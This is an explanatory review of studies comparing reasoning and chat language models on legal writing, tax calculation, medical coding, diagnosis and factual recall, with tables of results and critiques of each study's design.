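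Vincent AI's results are a bigger problem for the claim. According to Barry and colleagues, vLex built Vincent AI on GPT-4o, a chat model, and it too raised quality in four of the six assignments. Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, credits retrieval for this improvement over GPT-4. Retrieval may be part of the explanation, but one would expect it to improve accuracy more than clarity and organisation, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The ready-made prompts could also have helped, as could a newer base model or the change of assignments, both of which would apply to o1-preview as well. The tool that Worledge and colleagues tested also ran on a chat model and improved accuracy, although they had designed it for that one task.

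The best evidence for the claim comes from a comparison within the later trial, where o1-preview improved quality more than Vincent AI did on the same assignments and grading criteria, and without retrieval. In an earlier experiment with law exams, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. That makes o1-preview's effect on depth of analysis look like a real advance.

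But the advance may not be due to reasoning, and neither trial shows that reasoning models differ from chat models in kind rather than degree. A group of students using plain GPT-4o would have made the comparison much more informative, because OpenAI released that model only months before o1-preview.

### Newer models and practising lawyers

In 2026, four Minnesota professors (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz) published a trial with about 100 law students and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four stages, all of which concerned an obscure area of property law:

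1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five supplied sources into a memo stating the legal rule. Only one group used Gemini.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or notes.
3. Everyone applied the rule to a client's problem, with their own first memo to hand but no AI.
4. Everyone spent 20 minutes revising the second memo with Gemini.

Students who used Gemini for the first memo did 50% to 70% better on it and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better second memos, although nobody used AI for those. Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI had given them a stronger understanding of the law. But they may just have had better notes, since they could consult a first memo that Gemini had helped to write. The multiple-choice test is a better check on understanding because it was closed-book, and the professors report only that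 using AI did no harm there.

In the final stage, weak memos often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. Gemini may well have replaced good analysis with more ordinary analysis. But some memos score highly partly by luck, and these would tend to score lower on a second grading whatever the student did. Every student used Gemini for the revision, so there was no group revising without it to show how much of the decline was due to luck.

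The largest recent trial with practising lawyers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran it, and independent lawyers graded the lawyers' patent drafts without knowing who had used AI. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that access to an AI drafting assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.34 would move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile.

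Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more from the assistant than senior lawyers did, according to PyTorchKR's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). After 90 days, everyone reviewed a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. The result for juniors is weak evidence because only 24 of them did the review, and seven of those had not had the assistant. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Google paid for the trial and supplied the assistant.

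The patent trial's gain of 0.34 to 0.38 standard deviations is close to the 0.43 that GPT-4 added to students' contracts in 2023. Comparing these separate trials establishes little about whether the tools have improved, because practising lawyers are harder to help than students and patents are harder to draft than a house painter's contract. The patent and Gemini trials both compared AI with no AI, so neither can separate the effect of reasoning from that of a better model.

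### Professors' blind preferences

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen US professors of contract law wrote 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, along with short answers. They then judged 2,918 pairs of answers, one by a professor and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

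The professors who wrote the answers responded briefly to colleagues' questions, generally without doing research, much as they would in office hours. According to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, one professor won 3% of comparisons with the models and another won 51%. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* explains that the researchers matched the models' answers to the professors' in length and structure, so the models did not win merely by writing more.

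The two models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 75.9% of its comparisons, and NotebookLM, which won 74.7%. Only NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, had the professors' casebook. The 1.2-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 1.6 points, so the casebook made no detectable difference.

This study cannot show whether reasoning helped, because it did not test the same model with and without a reasoning trace. Nyarko and colleagues later used a chat model, Llama 4 Maverick, to judge more systems, and it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, ahead of ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That ranking compares different systems, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning either.

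Gemini won 74.2% of comparisons on hypotheticals, which require applying the law to new facts, and 77.2% on questions about recalling cases and statutory provisions. NotebookLM won 72.7% and 76.8%. If reasoning were the main source of the models' advantage, one might expect them to do best on hypotheticals. However, the differences are small enough to be chance, and they also depend on how well the professors answered each type of question.

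## Medicine, finance and other professions

In law, a reasoning trace helped most with long chains of deduction from rules in the prompt, and much less with citation form or clause extraction. If this pattern comes from how the models work rather than from something specific to law, it should also appear in medicine and finance. Researchers have run matched comparisons on tax calculation, medical coding and diagnosis, so these tasks are good ones for checking whether it does.

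### Calculating tax

Working out someone's income tax takes many steps, most of which use the result of an earlier one. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, gave models 100 invented cases and asked how much tax a person owed. The prompt contained nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguities, so the models had to recall very little. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar.

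In a second version, the models did not calculate anything. They received the tax rules already written as a computer program, along with five similar cases that people had translated into the same formal language. A model had to translate the facts of the new case, and the program worked out the tax. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 100:

| Chat and reasoning models | Calculating, chat | Calculating, reasoning | Translating, chat | Translating, reasoning |
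|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and its R1 version | 13 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 version | 9 | 43 | 70 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 22 | 74 | 78 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 48 | 56 | 87 | 81 |

The models in each of the first three pairs share a base model. Jurayj and colleagues only presume that GPT-4.1 and o3 do, because OpenAI launched them at about the same time and charged the same price for them.

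R1 beat V3 by 52 points on calculation, a gap of more than eight standard errors and far larger than its 3.4-point lead on LEXam's open questions. As in the precedent experiment, the calculation prompt included the rules, and only exact answers counted.

The chat model was better at translating in three of the four pairs. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long traces distract a model from the simpler job of imitating examples. For DeepSeek, however, the whole gap came from programs that did not run. R1 gave a wrong amount in 16 cases and V3 in 18, but R1's program did not run in 44 cases and V3's in 4. The Llama reasoning model, by contrast, gave more wrong amounts than the Llama chat model, 57 against 27.

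A more accurate model can still make more expensive errors. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of relying on each model by counting any overpaid tax in full and adding a 20% penalty for large underpayments. When calculating directly, o3 got eight more tax cases right than GPT-4.1, but its errors cost an average of $6,432 per case, compared with $533 for GPT-4.1.

In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) set a task that also requires recall. They work for Column Tax, a tax software company, and used 51 invented US tax returns from its tests. The prompt contained the taxpayer's data and short instructions for the main form, but not the other forms or the tax tables. Each model completed every return four times at each of five thinking levels. The table shows the percentage of returns with no errors on the lines the researchers checked.

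| Model | Off or lowest | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.84 | 22.55 | 20.10 | 27.45 | 25.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.29 | 14.22 | 12.25 | 17.65 | 23.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.82 | 10.29 | 15.20 | 22.55 | 25.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.35 | 28.43 | 31.37 | 31.37 | 30.88 |

Thinking roughly doubled or tripled three models' scores on whole tax returns, where a single wrong line makes a return incorrect. Opus 4's accuracy on individual lines rose much less, from 70.61% to 78.30% with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens.

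Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve, probably because it was already reasoning even at the lowest level. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* that users cannot turn its thinking off.

Some of the remaining errors were factual. For incomes below $100,000, US taxpayers must look up their tax in a table where each row covers a $50 range of income. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Opus 4 instead added 10% of $16,550 to 12% of the other $9,450 and got $2,789. The arithmetic is right, but the table gives $2,792. If Bock and colleagues had accepted errors of up to $5 per line, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best score would have been 52% rather than 32%.

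In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed to fill in a separate form for a health insurance credit. It often skipped this form at lower thinking levels. At the highest level it attempted the form but lacked the facts to complete it correctly, mixing up the line numbers and using the wrong figure for the federal poverty level.

### Labelling text as an expert would

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested models on tasks with few dependent steps. They took 200 items from each of five datasets labelled by experts and gave the models the same guidelines as the experts. In one dataset, a model had to decide whether a sentence about monetary policy was hawkish (suggesting tighter policy), dovish or neutral.

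Four chat models answered first directly and then with an instruction to think step by step. The table compares the best chat-model score on each dataset with the scores of two reasoning models, in per cent.

| Dataset and task | Best chat, direct | Best chat, step by step | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD: relations between names in financial text | 67.5 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
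| FOMC: monetary policy stance | 71.5 | 69.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| CUAD: contract clauses | 86.5 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| FoDS: parts of court decisions | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| CODA-19: parts of biomedical abstracts | 79.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 84.5 |

Tseng and colleagues checked the differences with McNemar's test, which suits two models that have answered the same questions. The test ignores every item that both models got right or both got wrong, and looks only at items that one model alone got right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the best step-by-step chat model on CODA-19, the published accuracies and p-value imply these counts:

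| | Chat model right | Chat model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude right** | 148 | 21 |
| **Claude wrong** | 7 | 24 |

The models differed on 28 items, and Claude won 21 of them. If the two were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 28 tosses split at least as unevenly as 21 to 7:

p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,7)] / 2²⁸ = 0.013

C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the chat model wins, and the factor of 2 accounts for an equally uneven split in the chat model's favour. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant. When the same chat model answered directly, the split was 21 to 11 and p was 0.110, so four more wins for the chat model made the difference non-significant.

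Tseng and colleagues ran 20 such tests, and only two were significant. Both compared Claude with the best step-by-step chat model, on CODA-19 and REFinD. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so this is weak evidence that the reasoning models were better.

It is not good evidence that they were equal either, because with 200 items a real difference of a few points can easily go undetected. The chat side also had an advantage, because its score on each dataset was the best of four models' scores. The best single chat model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 68.7% over the five datasets, while Claude averaged 72.9%.

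This comparison is also unmatched. The study's closest thing to a matched test is the step-by-step instruction, which leaves the weights unchanged. It lowered the average accuracy of each of the four chat models by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

### Coding tumour diagnoses

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. In the German version, C34 covers cancers of the bronchus and lung, and C34.2 is a cancer of the lung's middle lobe. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues asked models to code 2,024 short tumour descriptions from a hospital in Mainz. They ran three Qwen3 models both with and without thinking.

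With thinking off, the models gave the exact code in 7% to 17% of the replies that contained a valid code. Thinking did not raise this share and often lowered it. It also made the models more than 100 times slower, with answers taking 7.9 to 37 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 to 0.19 seconds without thinking.

Thinking did slightly raise the share of answers with the right first three characters. This makes sense if a model can work out from the description which organ is involved, but has to remember which digit the catalogue assigns to each part of that organ. Training the same models on question-and-answer pairs from public coding catalogues raised their exact accuracy to between 43% and 49%, so lack of knowledge was clearly a large part of the problem, as it was with the Bluebook.

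Because thinking was slow, Lenz and colleagues used it on only a tenth of the test data, so they could have missed a gain of a few points. Even a perfect coder could not have scored 100%, because only 70 of a sample of 100 descriptions contained enough information to determine the exact code.

### Diagnosis and medical records

Diagnosis requires medical knowledge and several steps of inference. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models the admission notes of 47 patients from ten Chinese hospitals. Physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which model had written them.

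DeepSeek-R1 got 30 fully right and V3 got 28. In Microsoft's Copilot, the reasoning version of GPT-4o got 30 right and the ordinary version 21, although it is unclear how closely matched the two are. The differences among the seven models tested were not significant (p = 0.14), but with only 47 patients, the study could not have detected a moderate benefit.

The same models also answered 12 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries. Some questions asked for a stated fact, such as the reason for admission, and others for a summary or an inference such as whether the patient needed urgent treatment.

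| Type of question | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-4o reasoning in Copilot | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 92.3% | 97.7% | 70% |
| Summary | 71.0% | 87.5% | 57% |
| Inference | 66.0% | 87.0% | 62% |

The gap is 21 points for inference and only five for extraction, which looks like the pattern in law. But the extraction gap may be small because GPT-4o made few extraction errors to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The reasoning version removed a similar share of the errors in all three rows. The two versions also ran in different products, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

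Results for psychiatry are mixed. According to *PsychiatryBench* (2025), thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score from 81.5% to 83.7% and left Gemini 2.5 Flash's almost unchanged (77.6% and 77.5%). With thinking, Gemini's score on diagnosis rose from 78.0% to 85.0%, but its score on a question-answering task fell from 83.5% to 79.3%.

Many diagnoses also depend on images. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, turned 1,089 published case reports into dialogues that reveal test results and scans in stages. GPT-5 gave a fully correct diagnosis in 27.27% of cases at minimal effort and 33.88% at medium effort, a gap of more than three standard errors. GPT-5 at medium effort was also one of the two model judges, so it graded its own answers. Both judges had to agree for a diagnosis to count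 as fully correct, which limits the effect of any bias.

In the same test, the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL did slightly worse than the non-thinking versions at all three model sizes. The largest model's share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 11.20% to 9.27%. That drop could be due to chance, but the thinking versions also missed more of the relevant facts and added more unsupported ones.

Misread scans may explain some of these failures. In one case, a model mistook gas in the bowel for gas in the gallbladder and diagnosed a gallbladder infection. Reasoning further from that observation would not have helped unless it led the model to re-examine the image.

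Hong and colleagues, who work mainly at ByteDance, found only small effects when they switched thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's own Seed1.5-VL. Thinking made little difference to short questions about radiology images and helped slightly more with writing captions. It also made the models less consistent when they answered the same yes-or-no question three times.

Reasoning models look far better in comparisons between unmatched models. *OpenMedEval*, which tested 172 open models on medical questions, reports that reasoning models outscored general-purpose ones by 20 to 40 percentage points. The matched comparisons of diagnosis show gaps of a few points, so much of that lead probably comes from other differences between the models.

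In the best-known study of diagnosis, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), o1 and two attending physicians diagnosed 79 emergency patients from their records, and two other physicians graded the answers blind. At triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. It also did better overall than GPT-4o. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026, Smithsonian magazine reports. It is good evidence that o1 could diagnose from written records, but o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison, too, doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

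### Finished work in many occupations

Professionals are usually paid for a finished document rather than a label or a number. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers this kind of work with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), practitioners grade GDPval by comparing a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. DAYJOB itself asks models to write documents such as credit memos, audit workpapers and appeal letters from a mixture of records.

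These tasks take much longer than most of those above. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours of expert time for the 220 public GDPval tasks. It describes another 83 tasks with a median of four hours and six reference files.

Rankings on such benchmarks compare models that are not matched on other characteristics. Each judgment combines recall and deduction, as an exam grade does, and also reflects file handling and presentation.

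### Sorting the tasks by steps and facts

The table sorts the main comparisons by how many dependent steps the task needs and how many specialist facts a model has to recall. Both ratings are rough judgments. The last column gives the percentage-point change with reasoning.

| Task | Dependent steps | Facts to recall | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax, rules supplied | Many | Few | Same base | +25 to +52 |
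| Completing tax returns | Many | Many | Same weights | +13 to +20 in three models, none in a fourth |
| Diagnosis from admission notes | Several | Many | Same base | +4, not significant |
| Diagnosis with images, GPT-5 | Several | Many | Same model, two effort levels | +7 |
| Diagnosis with images, Qwen3-VL | Several | Many | Thinking and non-thinking versions | −2 to 0 |
| Labelling expert text | Few | Some | Unmatched | −0.5 to +5.5 |
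| Coding tumours | Few | Many | Same weights | No gain |
| Translating tax facts | Few | Few | Same base | −41 to +5 |

The results broadly match those in law. Thinking produces large gains only in tax calculation, where each step builds on others, and little or no reliable gain in labelling and coding. The tax returns show that thinking can help even when a task requires many facts, but that requirement still causes some errors that thinking does not remove.

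Diagnosis seems to need several steps, yet reasoning did not help Qwen3-VL, and R1 barely beat V3. Perhaps experienced doctors and models both recognise many diseases from a familiar combination of findings, which would mean that diagnosis takes fewer steps than it seems to.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* reports another exception. Reasoning models averaged 43% at spotting non-standard terms in a report, which looks like a labelling task, while other models averaged 22%, though the comparison was unmatched.

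Further training can also change the size of the gap on the same task. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes medical training for the general-purpose model Gemma-4-31B. Before this training, thinking added 0.85 points on HealthBench Hard, a test of answers to difficult health questions. After the developers trained a thinking and a non-thinking version separately, the gap grew to 9.61 points. On four multiple-choice medical tests, by contrast, the non-thinking version gained up to 2.49 points from the training, while the thinking version hardly changed.

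## Whether thinking longer helps a model recall facts

In the matched comparisons, thinking did little for tasks that depend mainly on recall, such as coding tumours. One might expect this, because turning on thinking adds nothing to a model's weights. But a model can also fail to produce a fact that its weights contain, and a reasoning trace might help with that. The argument that reasoning closes the gap in factual accuracy has four premises:

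1. Many factual errors are failures to recall something that the weights contain.
2. Reasoning lets a model recall more of what its weights contain.
3. More wrong guesses do not cancel out this gain.
4. The weights contain the facts that a professional needs.

Researchers have tested premises 1 and 2 on general-knowledge questions without changing the model's weights. Premise 3 also depends on how training changes a model's willingness to answer, and premise 4 also depends on which cases and statutes the weights contain.

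### Facts that a model has encoded but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out why models get facts wrong. It distinguishes facts that a model never encoded in its weights (empty shelves) from facts that it encoded but cannot recall when asked (lost keys).

The test for encoding is whether a model can supply a fact when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. For example, one passage about the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it, and breaks off at "along with bassist". A model that continues with "Bobby Paterson" has probably encoded the fact. A second version of the test adds a direct question after the same passage.

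To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ask in different words who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed. The model answered each question eight times, and its grade was

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tests, with thinking off. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. These are some of the results, as percentages of all the facts:

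| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third. The smallest model mostly lacks the facts. Larger models encode far more, so a larger share of their errors are failures of recall.

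The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between encoding a fact and knowing it, because a model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact but four to count as knowing it. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded. It passed the two direct questions for 82.9%, which cuts the failure rate from 35% to 17%. That is still several times the 5% of facts it had not encoded, so premise 1 also holds for GPT-5 on the more lenient measure.

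Recall failures are most common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

Reverse questions are also harder. GPT-5 passed them for 74% of the facts it had encoded. When Calderon and colleagues made the same questions multiple-choice, most models did at least as well on the reverse questions as on the direct ones, so a model can apparently recognise an answer it fails to produce.

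Two other studies support premise 1. *Inside-Out* (2025) found strong signs that models encode more facts internally than they express. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took questions that models had got wrong and supplied the first token of the right answer. This hint corrected about 60% of the failures that thinking could also correct, but only 27% to 34% of the rest. If the weights contain an answer, both thinking and the hint should help the model recall it. However, some failures may be easier to correct by any method, and a first token makes guessing easier.

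### Turning thinking on

According to Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model has encoded but cannot recall directly. For GPT-5, 33.7% of all facts were in this group, and thinking recovered 64% of them (21.5% of all facts). Thinking recovers only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model has not encoded, perhaps because the model infers or guesses them, or because the passage tests missed some encoded facts.

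Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct questions.

These figures count the facts that a model gains from thinking and ignore those it loses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted both for Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The results for the 8B model were:

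| | Right with thinking | Wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without thinking** | 44.68% | 7.50% |
| **Wrong without thinking** | 11.74% | 36.08% |

Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. Answers that changed from wrong to right added 11.7 points, and answers that changed from right to wrong took away 7.5. The pattern was similar at all five model sizes. Wang and colleagues found that traces that led from a right answer to a wrong one often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes in both directions are probably variation between runs.

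Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found larger net gains. When they let gpt-oss-20b reason, its score rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on questions that people had typed into Google. Reasoning helped far more with the long derivations in competition mathematics, where the score rose from 25.9% to 80.9%. For the scores without reasoning, they forced the model to leave its reasoning trace empty. It normally writes a trace, so it may have done unusually badly without one.

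Reasoning training may also leave a model worse at recall than it could be. Telling four reasoning models to think step by step raised their scores on factual questions by 0.8 points on average, but did not help three of them with mathematics. Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA questions, rewarding correct answers. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its score on the Google questions from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, perhaps because a model of this size has not encoded most of those facts.

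### Why a trace helps with a simple fact

A reasoning trace helps models recall facts such as where Oasis played their first show, which is surprising because there is nothing to deduce. Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking only makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. Varied guessing would raise the chance of at least one correct answer in eight, but not the chance of seven or eight. The reasoning models improved on both.

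By contrast, step-by-step prompting made the Gemma 3 chat models more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right nearly every time. The benefit for recall may therefore depend on reasoning training, although the reasoning and chat models also differ in other ways.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the cause more directly. They used three hybrid models and collected 100 answers to each question with thinking on and 100 with it off. Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

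pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. With 5 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 42%.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified (a corrected version of SimpleQA) and EntityQuestions (which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"). The gap often widened as k grew, so thinking let models produce some correct answers that they almost never gave without it. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, though few questions had that label. Pass@1 matters most for professional use, because a lawyer who asks once gets only one answer.

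In the most striking experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. These are the scores for a single answer:

| Trace | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions in one set and 39 in the other, so the comparison is approximate, but a meaningless trace still seems to provide most of the single-answer gain.

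A likely reason is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, whatever they mean. To check whether part of the gain came merely from being in thinking mode, Gekhman and colleagues also tried a trace with the sentence written only once. It did worse than the repeated version, so length itself helps, though on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

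Whether meaningless tokens help depends on the model and the task. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised the score of Kimi, an open model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on a two-fact addition task, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek's from 21.1% to 24.1%. A large Qwen3 model did not improve on that task but did on another.

The content of a trace also matters. Traces for simple questions contain few deductions but often mention related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking off.

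Asked for the 10th king of Nepal without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla, which is wrong. In thinking mode it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. With thinking off but the other kings supplied, it was right again. With a meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. (The example is not pure recall, because counting to ten is a small piece of deduction.)

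On both sets of questions, the lists of facts raised pass@k well above the level reached with meaningless text of the same length. A smaller benefit remained when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

The model writes these facts itself and may get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in the traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

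Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with a false fact against that of traces without one. They took the fitted slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 as evidence that false facts do harm, since both are below 1. This evidence is weaker than the pooled figures suggest, because some of the rates come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates would push the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm.

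Choosing only reasoning traces whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts this way requires a web search for each one, and anyone with a search tool could look up the answer instead.

### Thinking longer still

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, seem to contradict all this. They tested 14 reasoning models without tools, and most were told to answer only when sure. Yet when they compared thinking on with thinking off, their results mostly support premise 2. These are percentages of all the SimpleQA questions they asked:

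| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Hallucination ratio, off | Hallucination ratio, on | Abstentions, off | Abstentions, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 39.5 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 66.7 |

("Off" means minimal effort for GPT-5, which produced no reasoning tokens. Claude's prompt did not ask it to abstain when unsure, because with that instruction it abstained on more than 80% of questions.)

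GPT-5's share of questions attempted rose by 11.7 points and its share answered correctly rose by 21.3 points, so attempting more questions cannot explain the whole gain.

With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash got more questions right but also many more wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 30% to 32%. Without thinking, it may have been able to recall some of the extra right answers but abstained because it was unsure, so the increase in right answers is poor evidence of better recall. Overall, thinking made Gemini more useful only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.52 times the benefit of a right one.

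Qwen3-8B recalled nothing extra. It made far fewer errors, but only because it abstained more.

FRAMES is a set of questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's accuracy on it rose from 14.6% to 64.9% when it thought longer. As in law and tax, the largest gain came on a task where later steps depend on earlier ones.

The negative result in the title comes from making models think for longer when they were already thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy almost didn't change. On SimpleQA, more effort raised GPT-5's hallucination ratio by 9 points, o3-mini's by 12 and gpt-oss-20b's by 25. GPT-5 at high effort therefore made about as many errors as it did without thinking, though it still got many more questions right.

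There were exceptions. Both Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points of accuracy on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut off their reasoning. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain. Grok-3 mini's error rate was 4.4 points lower at high effort, but in 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an error, it declined to answer.

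Zhao and colleagues traced the new errors to questions that a model had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had not attempted at low effort. A high figure is expected, because a new error can only come from a question that the model had previously got right or not attempted, and gpt-oss-20b gets very few SimpleQA questions right. But the explanation must be broadly correct, because if errors rise by 25 points and accuracy barely changes, abstentions must fall by about 25 points.

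One pair of traces shows how this can happen. The question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years, including 2012, and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it suggested 2005, then wrote that his CV might list that year and that it recalled seeing his name on the 2005 list, though it had access to neither document. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

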